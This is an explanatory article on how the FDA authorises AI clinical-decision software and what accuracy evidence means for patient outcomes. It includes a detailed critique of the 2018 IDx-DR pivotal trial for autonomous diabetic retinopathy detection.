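# AI tools for clinical decisions: the trials behind their authorisation, the criticism of those trials, and the effect in practice

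## How AI medical software is authorised in the United States, and what its evidence must show

Artificial intelligence (AI) software for clinical decisions takes in data about a patient, such as a photograph of the retina, a mammogram or a series of blood-pressure readings, and returns a finding, a score or a recommendation. Some of it is autonomous, meaning that its result stands without a clinician reading the data. Most of it is assistive, meaning that a clinician sees the output and decides. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of this software as medical devices, and a company usually needs the agency's authorisation to sell it. Manufacturers mostly get authorisation by showing that the output is accurate, and a product often goes on sale before anyone has studied whether it improves patients' health.

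The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. As of late November, the list's latest revision was from 4 September 2026, according to *CDRH New* (2026), the update log of the FDA's device centre. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the FDA's file, counts 1,614 devices in that revision, and the newest decision in it dates from 29 June. The true number is almost certainly higher, because FDA staff find devices mainly by searching the public summaries of their decisions for AI-related words. They warn readers that the list is not comprehensive.

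### When software counts as a medical device

Whether a product is a device under US law depends mainly on the purpose its maker intends for it. Any product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a device, including software. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, distinguishes software that performs a medical function on its own from software built into a machine such as a scanner, both of which the FDA regulates.

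Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness, keeping electronic patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excluded some clinical decision support software if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This exemption matters a good deal for sepsis alerts.

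A device's intended use also limits its authorisation. Every device has an indication for use, which specifies the patients, purpose and setting for which the FDA has authorised it. Clearance to sell software that moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's queue does not allow a company to sell the same algorithm for diagnosis.

### The risk classes and the three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products, such as tongue depressors, and most of them need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk products, including most AI software. Class III covers products whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone, such as pacemakers. Manufacturers in every class must follow general controls, which include registering with the agency, reporting adverse events and running a quality system. For a class II device, the FDA can add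 special controls, which are requirements it writes for one type of product, such as a performance test or a statement on the label.

Most class II devices reach the market by the 510(k) route, which is named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and dates from the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. According to an FDA draft guidance, the manufacturer must notify the agency at least 90 days before marketing the device. Reviewers then ask whether the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology must either match or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

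The evidence for image software is typically retrospective. The company gathers stored scans, establishes the correct answer for each from biopsy results or a panel of experts, runs the software and reports how often its output matches that answer. If the software is meant to help clinicians read images, the company often adds a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software. Neither kind of study changes patients' care.

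A new type of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can file a De Novo request, and the reviewers assess whether general controls, with special controls where necessary, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Because the manufacturer cannot rely on an older product to show this, clinical studies in the intended setting are more common in De Novo requests. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA aims to decide a De Novo request within 150 review days, compared with 90 for a 510(k).

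Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding route, and the FDA reserves it for class III devices. The manufacturer must show with clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, and cannot rely on equivalence to another product. Very little AI software uses this route. RAPS (2025), the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported on a study of the 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 had come through 510(k) and 22 through De Novo, so at most four had come through PMA.

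The FDA clears a device by 510(k), grants a De Novo request and approves a PMA application, and "authorised" covers all three. Companies and journalists often write "FDA-approved" for any of them, which makes a 510(k) clearance sound like a PMA approval.

### How one grant opens the way for later devices

Software for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, shows how the routes connect. In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, an autonomous system that examines retinal photographs (its maker now trades as Digital Diagnostics). The grant created a new class II category, the retinal diagnostic software device, and any product in it could then serve as a predicate. The FDA's total product life cycle (TPLC) page for the category lists five findings of substantial equivalence: two for Digital Diagnostics, two for AEYE Health and one for Eyenuk. For each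 finding, the company had to show that its version belonged in the category and performed adequately, but did not have to argue again that software of this kind could be safe and effective.

The special controls for the category define adequate performance. The manufacturer must supply clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and the two predictive values, and evidence of how much results vary with the operator and the camera. These measure how well the software reads images of the eye, but the controls do not require the manufacturer to find out whether patients kept their sight.

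Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in evidence pass down chains of predicates, many of which never had rigorous clinical validation. Small differences can also add up along a chain, so the last device may differ noticeably from the product in the original study even if each device closely resembles its predicate. Shapiro, however, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends comparison with a predicate as the right approach for most medical devices, and notes that 98% of the devices needing premarket review go through it.

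The FDA's refusal of a petition on 1 April 2026 gave some evidence of what 510(k) reviewers catch. Harrison.ai, an Australian developer of radiology software, had asked the agency to exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) under certain conditions, chiefly that the manufacturer already held a clearance for a similar device and had a plan for monitoring the product after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency had examined several years of clearances under one product code for computer-aided detection and diagnosis. Its reviewers had put every one of those submissions on hold at some point, each time for reasons that included faults in the performance testing or its results. Many of the manufacturers already had an authorised product of the same kind.

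The agency also rejected the petitioner's claim that radiologists would readily notice when a change had made the software worse. Without a biopsy, a radiologist often cannot know whether the software was right to flag a spot on a screening mammogram, and an error may come to light only after it has harmed the patient. The refusal became final in September, so all four types still need a 510(k).

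This is fairly good evidence that review before sale helps ensure accuracy. It does not answer the complaint of Abulibdeh and colleagues, which is about patients' health. A reviewer can catch every flaw in a test set and still clear a product whose effect on patients nobody has measured.

### Breakthrough designation and planned updates

Companies often announce that a device has received breakthrough designation, a status that a manufacturer can request before seeking authorisation by any of the three routes. Congress created the current programme in 2016 for devices that could diagnose or treat life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively and that also meet a further condition, such as having no authorised alternative. The manufacturer gets earlier and more frequent contact with reviewers, and priority review when it files. The FDA can grant the designation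 on a reasonable expectation of benefit, before the main study has reported, but the device must still meet the same standard for authorisation.

More than 1,200 devices have received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation, according to a figure from the health news site STAT quoted by IntuitionLabs. In June 2026, the company Aidoc announced a designation for First Read, software that analyses chest X-rays and drafts the report text, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation means that the FDA finds the idea promising, but it is not evidence that the product works and does not permit the company to sell it.

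Developers of AI software want to retrain it on new data or extend it to another make of scanner after the FDA has authorised it. Ordinarily, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new submission. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA authority to accept a predetermined change control plan, which covers such changes in advance, and the agency published final guidance on these plans for AI software in August 2025.

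A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has three parts, according to Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*: a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer may make a listed change without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol exactly. Changes outside the plan fall under the usual rules. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) adds in its summary of the guidance that manufacturers should describe how they will monitor performance in real use, including set triggers and a way to roll an update back. Al-Faruque's *PCCPs* (2025) reports that an FDA official, Jessica Paulsen, advised companies to reserve plans for changes that would otherwise need a new submission.

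Predetermined change control plans are still uncommon. IntuitionLabs cites a tally in which 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had one. *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026), an order in the Federal Register, established a class II device type whose name includes such a plan. The FDA published the order in June 2026, although the classification had applied since 24 February 2023. If a plan's protocol tests only whether a new version reads images as well as the old one, every later version has the same kind of evidence behind it as the first.

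### What the accuracy figures mean

A few proportions summarise most evidence for authorisation. The table shows an invented test on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Test negative | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. A patient with a result wants to know the chance that it is right, which the predictive values measure. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, here 90 of 270, or 33%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right, here 720 of 730, or almost 99%.

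Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If the same test goes to 1,000 people of whom only 20 are ill, it flags 18 of them and 196 healthy people, and the positive predictive value drops to about 8%. Sensitivity and specificity have not moved. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of the tested people who have the disease. A manufacturer that enrols many sick people in its study, often for the sound reason that it needs enough cases to measure sensitivity, will therefore see a better positive predictive value than a screening clinic will.

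The software usually gives each patient a score and reports a positive result when the score is above a cut-off that the manufacturer chose. A lower cut-off catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. Researchers often summarise performance over all possible cut-offs with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A hospital cannot work out from the AUC alone how many false alarms its staff would face in a day, because it also needs to know the cut-off and the prevalence of the disease.

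These figures can mislead even when they are calculated correctly, because they depend on the reference standard and on who was tested. The reference standard is the method that investigators treat as the truth. If it is a panel of doctors, the software can at best agree with the panel. Investigators who compare patients with advanced disease against healthy volunteers will overestimate sensitivity and specificity, because they leave out the harder cases in between. This is called spectrum bias.

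### Surrogate endpoints and patient outcomes

An endpoint is what a study measures to judge success. Patient outcomes are results that matter directly to the patient, such as death, illness, disability, loss of sight and quality of life. A surrogate endpoint is measured in place of a patient outcome. For example, the number of polyps a doctor finds during a colonoscopy is a surrogate for whether the patient later develops colorectal cancer.

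Abulibdeh and colleagues classified trials by their primary endpoints. They counted mortality, major illness such as stroke, hospital admission, quality of life and daily functioning as patient-centred. They counted sensitivity, specificity, AUC and physiological readings with no link to clinical events as surrogates, and put process measures, such as faster workflow, in a separate group. The scheme is strict, and some would dispute its boundaries, since saving an hour in treating a stroke is a process measure but affects disability fairly directly. Still, it separates types of outcome that announcements tend to blur together.

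Surrogates are popular because they give results sooner and with far fewer participants. Every patient has a blood pressure to measure, but few have a stroke in any given year. However, a surrogate can improve when the patient does not. The standard cautionary example comes from cardiology. After a heart attack, patients with extra heartbeats die more often, so doctors gave drugs that suppressed the extra beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which ran in the late 1980s, more patients died on two of these drugs than on placebo, even though the trial had enrolled people in whom the drugs did suppress the beats.

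### How the standard for a new drug differs

Before it approves a new drug, the FDA must find "substantial evidence" that the drug has its claimed effect, and by law this evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled clinical investigations. These are usually large randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the drug and the investigators fix the primary endpoint beforehand. A class II device cleared by 510(k) must instead be shown to be equivalent to a predicate. Its pivotal trial, the main study behind the request, need not be randomised and often has no comparison group.

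Abulibdeh and colleagues call this disparity stark, and they are right about trial design. The contrast is weaker on endpoints, because the FDA approves many drugs on surrogate measures, including blood pressure, blood sugar and, under its accelerated programme, tumour shrinkage. But even then, investigators give the drug to patients and compare their results with those of other patients. When image-reading software is cleared on stored scans, there is no equivalent comparison, because the software has not yet changed anybody's treatment.

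There is a reasonable case for requiring somewhat different evidence for software than for drugs. A drug acts on the body and can have unforeseeable side effects, whereas software affects patients only through what people do with its output. A test may also serve many diseases and treatments, and a randomised trial for each would be expensive and slow, perhaps taking longer than developing the software. The strength of this case depends on how reliably a correct output leads to a better result for the patient.

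### From a right answer to a healthier patient

For diagnostic software to help someone, five things have to happen:

1. The patient takes the test, and the software produces a result.
2. The result is right.
3. Someone acts on it. The patient attends the specialist visit, or the clinician changes the plan.
4. Treatment follows.
5. The treatment helps, more than whatever would have happened without the software.

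Losing patients at any step from testing to treatment reduces the number who benefit. In an invented example, 100 people in a population have a disease and 80 of them take the test. Software with 90% sensitivity flags 72, half of those (36) attend the specialist visit, 30 receive treatment, and treatment spares 15 of them serious harm. Raising the sensitivity to 95% would increase the number spared to about 16. Keeping the same software but persuading three quarters of the flagged patients to attend would increase it to 22 or 23. In general, once a test is good, making it more accurate helps little if people drop out later.

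Even the 15 may overstate the benefit, because a doctor or an existing test would have diagnosed some of those patients anyway. The software's effect is only the additional diagnoses, which must be weighed against the harm to healthy people with false alarms, who may go through an unnecessary biopsy or course of antibiotics.

A pivotal accuracy study measures whether the software's result is right. If the investigators also count the people for whom the software gave no result, they learn something about whether the test can be done, though only with trained staff and volunteers. The study does not measure what the patient and clinician do next, whether treatment follows or whether it helps, so these remain assumptions. With assistive software, the clinician may also ignore a correct output or follow a wrong one. A reader study measures part of this effect, but the readers know that their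 answers will not affect a patient's care.

Good accuracy is sometimes most of the evidence that AI software needs. If earlier trials have shown that treating a disease at a certain stage works, and the software finds the same disease at the same stage as the existing test, its users can rely on the results of those trials, provided that patients turn up. They can't do so when the software finds different patients. More sensitive software picks up smaller and earlier abnormalities that nobody in the old trials had, and some of these would never have caused trouble. Earlier trials may also be no guide for software that predicts an event hours ahead, since doctors may have no proven treatment for something that has not happened yet. In those cases, the only way to find out whether the software helps patients is a trial that follows them to an outcome.

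## IDx-DR: the pivotal trial of autonomous diabetic retinopathy detection

Diabetic retinopathy develops when years of high blood sugar damage the small vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessel walls first bulge into tiny sacs (microaneurysms), then leak blood and fatty deposits. In proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, fragile new vessels grow and can bleed into the eye or pull the retina loose. Fluid may also cause swelling (diabetic macular oedema) in the macula, the central part of the retina that people use for reading.

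Laser treatment and injections into the eye can prevent much of the vision loss from diabetic retinopathy, and they work best before the patient notices anything wrong. Doctors therefore recommend regular eye examinations, usually once a year, but many patients do not have them. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) estimated that fewer than 50% of American patients keep to the schedule and that more than 24,000 Americans lose vision to the disease each year. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) cited a study of insurance claims in which only 15.3% of people with diabetes had regular eye examinations.

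When the FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, Malvina Eydelman, who directed its division for eye devices, pointed to the problem of patients skipping the eye doctor, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. Most of these patients still visit a primary care clinic, where the software could test them.

### How the software reaches a result

IDx-DR works with one camera, the Topcon NW400. An operator on the clinic's staff photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and once on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The first of two algorithms checks whether the four photographs show the right area of the retina and whether their focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If not, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops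 and can try up to three more times.

The second algorithm looks for the disease, with separate detectors for signs an ophthalmologist would look for, including microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits). Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from labelled examples, and the developers trained them on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another model combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient. If the software detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy (mtmDR), the patient should see an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient should be retested in 12 months.

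Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021), in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this design makes IDx-DR "explicitly not a black box" and lowers the risk of racial bias. Two of the three hold shares in the company. The first claim fits the overall design better than the individual detectors. A doctor can name what each detector looks for, but most of the detectors are trained networks, and the clinic receives only the final result.

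They also write that the company accepts liability for the software's performance, since no doctor checks the images. In *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis*, a commentary published alongside the trial, Keane and Topol (2018) question the word "autonomous" because somebody still has to take the photographs. A person does take them, but the software makes the diagnosis without a human reader.

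### What the investigators did in 2017

Between January and July 2017, the investigators enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites in the United States. They excluded people with symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters. The camera operators were existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye and received four hours' training. Before the trial began, they also had to document that they had successfully imaged 10 people, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces.

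The first attempt had a 65% chance of producing four usable photographs, and 23.6% of participants needed eye drops to widen their pupils. After the IDx-DR test, a certified ophthalmic photographer widened every participant's pupils and used a different camera to take four stereoscopic pairs of wide-field photographs of each eye, covering more than twice the area photographed for the software. Participants also had an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which uses light to measure the thickness of the retina.

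These images went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has graded retinal photographs for many of the main trials of treatments for the disease. Three readers, who did not know the software's result, graded each set by majority vote on the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) severity scale. Participants had mtmDR if either eye was at level 35 or higher or had macular oedema. The term "more than mild" is confusing here because level 35 is mild on the ETDRS scale but moderate in the international classification.

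The investigators could compare the software with the reading centre in 819 people:

| | mtmDR on the reference standard | No mtmDR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected mtmDR | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software did not detect mtmDR | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Observed sensitivity was 87.4%, compared with 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) in the prespecified statistical model. Observed specificity was 89.5%, compared with 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) in the model. The software flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or higher, including all 16 people with proliferative disease. Of the 25 people it missed, 24 were at level 35 and the other had macular oedema.

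This was a single-group accuracy study, not a randomised trial. Every participant had both examinations, and nobody received usual care for comparison. Clinic staff did not see the software's results, so those results could not have changed anyone's treatment. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) use IDx-DR as their main example and conclude that people can only hypothesise from such a trial that patients benefit. In *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, an independent review for family doctors, Savoy (2020) considered the software reliable but reached the same conclusion about its benefit to vision.

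As an accuracy study, however, the trial was demanding. The investigators enrolled consecutive patients in the setting where clinics would use the product. The operators were novices, and nobody could alter the software during the trial. Most of the stored-scan studies behind 510(k) clearances have none of these features.

### The 75% target and the 85% target

The trial did not show that the software's sensitivity was above 85%, though the abstract suggests that it did. Abràmoff and colleagues write there that the software exceeded all its "pre-specified superiority endpoints", which they give as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

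The trial had to rule out two null hypotheses, that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%. To work out how many people to enrol, the investigators assumed higher values, known as the alternative hypotheses. If the true sensitivity was 85%, enrolling 149 people with mtmDR would give them an 85% chance of ruling out a sensitivity below 75%.

The results did rule out a sensitivity as low as 75%, since the lower confidence bound was 81.1%. Ruling out 85% would have required the software to find about 180 of the 198 cases instead of 173. The distinction makes no difference for specificity, because the whole confidence interval lies above 82.5%.

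Keane and Topol took 85% sensitivity to be the endpoint agreed with the FDA and pointed out that the confidence interval included it. McCradden and colleagues define success as sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, which matches the statistical plan. The FDA's summary gives 85% and 82.5% as the "performance thresholds" and omits the lower figures, so its readers cannot tell which thresholds the trial tested against.

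In their 2024 trial of a version with a handheld camera, Abràmoff and colleagues used the same bounds, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity, but this time called the tests non-inferiority tests. Such tests check that a product is not worse than a standard by more than a set margin. Experts consulted in a process led by the FDA had set the standard at 80% for both measures, so the margins were 5 and 2.5 percentage points. "Non-inferiority" would have been the better word in 2018 too. The 2018 trial showed that sensitivity was very probably above 80%, and the best estimate happened to fall slightly above 85%.

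### The effect of recruiting high-risk patients

Partway through the trial, the investigators began recruiting patients with poorly controlled diabetes, because they needed enough people with mtmDR to measure sensitivity. These recruits had high HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, or high fasting blood sugar. The protocol had provided for this enrichment, and the statistician who started it did not know the software's results.

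Of the 819 people analysed, 319 were recruited through enrichment, and 101 of those (32%) had mtmDR, compared with 97 of the other 500 (19%). Abràmoff and colleagues report an overall prevalence of 23.8%, although 198 of 819 is 24.2%, and describe the sample as representative of Americans with diabetes. The 19% is probably closer to the prevalence in an ordinary clinic.

Enrichment can cause spectrum bias, so the investigators used a model to estimate what specificity would have been without the enriched recruits. This raised the figure from 89.5% to 90.7%. They did not correct sensitivity, reasoning that enrichment was meant to bring in more severe cases. That explains why they enriched the sample, but it does not justify applying the uncorrected sensitivity to a clinic with milder cases.

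Any bias probably raised the measured sensitivity. The software found everyone at level 43 or above and missed only people with milder disease, so including more severe cases increases its sensitivity. Among the 160 people with mtmDR that did not yet threaten their vision, it found 136, or 85%.

The paper does not give sensitivity separately for the 101 enriched cases and the 97 others. If the software had found 95 of the 101, for example, it would have found 78 of the 97, or about 80%. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of HbA1c on sensitivity, which suggests that the difference between the two groups was not very large. But with 25 missed cases, they could have detected only a large effect.

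According to Abràmoff and colleagues, some other developers have added patients who were already under the care of eye specialists. Those patients tend to have the kinds of retinopathy that doctors find easiest to recognise. This method is worse than recruiting people for high blood sugar, because no one had yet diagnosed any retinopathy they had.

### The people without a result

The main analysis left out 73 of the 892 participants who completed the procedures. The reading centre had no complete grade for 40 of them, and IDx-DR could not get usable images of the other 33. Ten of those 33 had mtmDR, so the main analysis included 198 of the 208 mtmDR cases that the reading centre graded.

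If the ten people with mtmDR who got no result count as missed, sensitivity drops to 173 of 208, or 83.2%. If the clinic refers everyone without a result to a specialist, sensitivity is 183 of 208, or 88.0%. The clinic would then also refer the 23 people without a result who did not have mtmDR, which lowers the observed specificity from 89.5% to 86.3%.

The second calculation follows the product's label, which tells clinics to retest or refer patients without a result. *Practice Guidelines for Ocular Telehealth-Diabetic Retinopathy, Third Edition* also advises treating an unreadable image as a positive finding. But clinics have to act on that advice. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a later study of routine use, found that sensitivity and specificity both fell when it counted patients without a usable image.

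Keane and Topol were more concerned about the 40 people whom the reading centre could not grade, because the investigators had described the trial as "intention-to-screen", a design in which the analysis should include everyone enrolled. Abràmoff and colleagues did run a worst-case analysis, assuming that the reading centre would have contradicted the software on all 40, and found a sensitivity of 80.7% (76.7% to 84.2%). The interval still excludes 75%, but the point estimate is below 85%.

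The missing participants also differed from those analysed. Of the missing, 48% had a cloudy lens or one that could not be graded, compared with 10% of those analysed. They were more likely to be 65 or over (48% compared with 31%) and to be Black (47% compared with 28%). Abràmoff and colleagues report a significant difference only in the state of the lens, but simple comparisons of the age and race proportions each give a p-value below 0.01. Cataract is common in older people with diabetes, so a clinic with many elderly patients should expect more unreadable images than the trial's 4%.

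The FDA's summary first gives the same counts as the paper, 40 ungraded and 33 unreadable, but a page later gives 35 and 38. It still puts the share of people with a usable result at 96.1%, which is correct only if 33 were unreadable. With 38, the share would be 95.6%.

The summary and the paper also describe the worst-case analysis differently. In the summary, the calculation covers 35 people and assumes that all of them had mtmDR, yet it gives exactly the same sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals as the paper's, so at least one description must be wrong. These discrepancies would not change the verdict on the product, but they matter because the summary is the official account of why the FDA authorised it.

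### What a positive result is worth in an ordinary clinic

Of the 238 people whom the software flagged in the trial, 173 had mtmDR, a positive predictive value of 72.7%. The negative predictive value was 95.7%. Both figures come from a sample in which almost a quarter of people had the condition. The table applies the corrected sensitivity and specificity (87.2% and 90.7%) to 1,000 people with a usable result, at four levels of prevalence. The positive predictive value in the first row is slightly higher than the trial's 72.7% because it uses the corrected specificity.

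| Prevalence of mtmDR | Found | Missed | Flagged without mtmDR | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.2% (whole trial) | 211 | 31 | 71 | 75% | 96% |
| 19.4% (trial without enrichment) | 169 | 25 | 75 | 69% | 97% |
| 10% | 87 | 13 | 84 | 51% | 98% |
| 5% | 44 | 6 | 88 | 33% | 99% |

At 10% prevalence, about half of the people the software refers do not have mtmDR, and at 5% two thirds do not. Prevalence could fall this low in a clinic that tests the same patients every year, because people with the disease are referred to a specialist in each round, leaving fewer to find in the next. Abràmoff and colleagues put prevalence at 20% to 25% in recent primary care studies but acknowledge that it varies with how long a place has been screening.

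A needless referral for retinopathy does little direct harm, since the patient should have had an eye examination anyway. But it uses up a specialist's appointment, and these are scarce in many of the places where the software would be most useful.

### Lower accuracy than in the laboratory, higher than old figures for doctors

In a laboratory study, an almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97%, 10 percentage points higher than in the clinics. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging*, an older version had a similar sensitivity but a specificity of only 59.4%, which neural networks then raised to 87%.

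Abràmoff and colleagues had expected performance to drop from the laboratory study and offer three reasons. The experts in the laboratory study viewed only the photographs that the software analysed, whereas the Wisconsin readers viewed a much larger area of the retina in three dimensions. Professional photographers took the Wisconsin images, while novices took the images for the software. The trial also enrolled patients prospectively, which reduces spectrum bias.

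Their 2024 trial suggests how much the first reason matters. The software's sensitivity was 97.3% per eye when the reference standard was the Wisconsin readers' opinion of the same handheld photographs, but 79.6% when the same results were compared with wide-field photographs and OCT scans. Against that fuller standard, the readers' own sensitivity from the handheld photographs was 67.2%.

So the drop from 97% to 87% is probably due more to a stricter reference standard than to worse software. The lower figure is still the relevant one for patients, because the software can't detect disease outside the photograph. This problem was rare in a small study, *Comparison of early diabetic retinopathy staging in asymptomatic patients*. The software and human graders agreed in 36 of 54 patients. The graders found a more severe stage than the software did in no patients when they assessed the standard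 area, and in one when they assessed the whole retina, out to its far edge.

Abràmoff and colleagues compare IDx-DR's 87% sensitivity with the 33%, 34% and 73% that ophthalmologists examining the eye directly achieved against the ETDRS standard in earlier studies. No ophthalmologist examined the IDx-DR trial's participants for comparison. The earlier studies had different patients, and two of them date from 1993 and 2004. The spread from 33% to 73% also suggests that sensitivity depends a good deal on the examiners and the patients.

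The 2024 paper changes the figure for doctors to "around 30–40%", citing two studies and omitting the 73%. The trial did not test whether the software finds more mild retinopathy than a hurried examination does, though this is quite plausible. The paper also gives no specificity for the doctors.

### Whether the reference standard can stand in for eyesight

The best answer to the complaint that nobody measured patients' vision is that the reference standard, the ETDRS scale for grading retinal photographs, is linked to patient outcomes. Its levels come from long studies that recorded what happened to patients' eyes, so each grade carries a known risk. Abràmoff and colleagues call this a prognostic standard, or level 1. A level 2 standard also comes from a reading centre with a fixed method but has no proven link to outcomes.

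In *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms*, Domalpally, Chew and colleagues (2026) accept the ETDRS scale as a level 1 reference standard for diabetic retinopathy because its grades correlated strongly with vision in large trials. Their panel met to agree on an equivalent standard for age-related macular degeneration. Its members included Abràmoff, who had helped devise the system of levels, and Keane, who had criticised the IDx-DR trial.

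The evidence for the claim is old but strong. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, untreated people at level 35 or higher had an 18.5% risk of proliferative retinopathy within three years, against 1.8% or less for people at level 20 or below. Untreated people with one type of macular oedema had a 24% risk of at least moderate vision loss after three years, against about 1.4% for people with neither oedema nor significant retinopathy.

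They go too far in applying these risks directly to the software's output. A positive result from IDx-DR is not equivalent to a grade from the Wisconsin readers, since 27% of the positives in the pivotal trial were wrong. Allowing for the errors, the risk of proliferative disease would be about 14% after a positive result and up to 2.5% after a negative one.

They also state that a positive result means a 35% risk of moderate or worse vision loss within three years if the patient goes untreated. That figure is extrapolated for people with oedema at the centre of the macula, whom no trial has left untreated. Only 42 of the 819 people in the pivotal trial had oedema of any kind.

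The prognostic standard makes IDx-DR's accuracy more meaningful than that of software tested only for agreement with a panel of doctors, because it shows that the software detects disease that threatens sight. Whether detecting that disease in a primary care clinic saves anyone's sight depends on the care patients receive afterwards.

The American Academy of Ophthalmology's guidance for about 160 of the 198 people with mtmDR was more frequent check-ups, not immediate evaluation. They would benefit only if they kept attending check-ups for years, but the camera was put in the clinic because people like them often do not attend.

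The reference standard for the primary analysis used photographs alone, from which the readers identified only six of the 19 people whose OCT scans showed oedema at the centre of the macula. When the investigators added the scans to the reference standard, sensitivity was 85.9%. The software flagged 16 of the 19, more than the readers identified from far better photographs, although some of those 16 may have had other signs of retinopathy.

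### Glaucoma and other diseases that the software does not look for

The Wisconsin readers noticed an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people. IDx-DR flagged five of them for retinopathy and gave the other six a negative result. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about a third of people with this sign have glaucoma, which would mean two missed cases of glaucoma among 819 people. The software also gave a negative result to 13 of the 26 people with possible signs of macular degeneration.

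The investigators did not design IDx-DR to find these diseases, and they note that the evidence for screening is weaker for these diseases than for retinopathy. But an eye doctor doing the yearly examination would look for them. Savoy warns that patients or clinicians might delay a full examination after a reassuring result, and Keane and Topol mention rarer dangers, including a detached retina and melanoma inside the eye.

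According to its label, IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, and people with diabetes should see an eye specialist for that. The FDA's page for this type of device lists one adverse-event report, received in 2025 and coded as glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye. The page does not list the product or the cause, and very few missed cases of glaucoma would lead to a report.

### Who paid for the trial and who ran it

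IDx paid for the trial, and its authors designed it with advice from the FDA. Michael Abràmoff, the lead author, was a shareholder, director and employee of the company and held relevant patents through the University of Iowa. James Folk was also a shareholder, and Philip Lavin, who analysed the data, was a paid statistical consultant to the company. The other two authors declared no competing interests.

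The investigators registered the trial before it started and published the protocol and the analysis plan. A contract research organisation managed the data, and another firm locked the software and kept the company away from it and from the results until the data were final. These arrangements make it hard to tamper with results, but they don't affect how the investigators describe their findings afterwards, and most of the problems are in that description.

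Manufacturer involvement is normal in this field. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 36 products that regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States had authorised for reading eye images. Of the 131 studies of these products, only 37% were independent of the manufacturer and only 11 were interventional, meaning that the investigators changed something about patients' care.

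### The FDA's decision

IDx filed its De Novo request on 12 January 2018. The FDA had already designated the product a breakthrough device, as the University of Iowa (2018) reported in early February. The agency granted the request on 11 April, 89 days after the filing.

Besides the pivotal trial, the reviewers had a small study of the test's consistency. Twenty-four participants, half of them with mtmDR, each took the whole test 10 times, with three operators and two cameras. The software gave usable results for 235 of the 240 sets of images, and only one result differed from the others for the same person.

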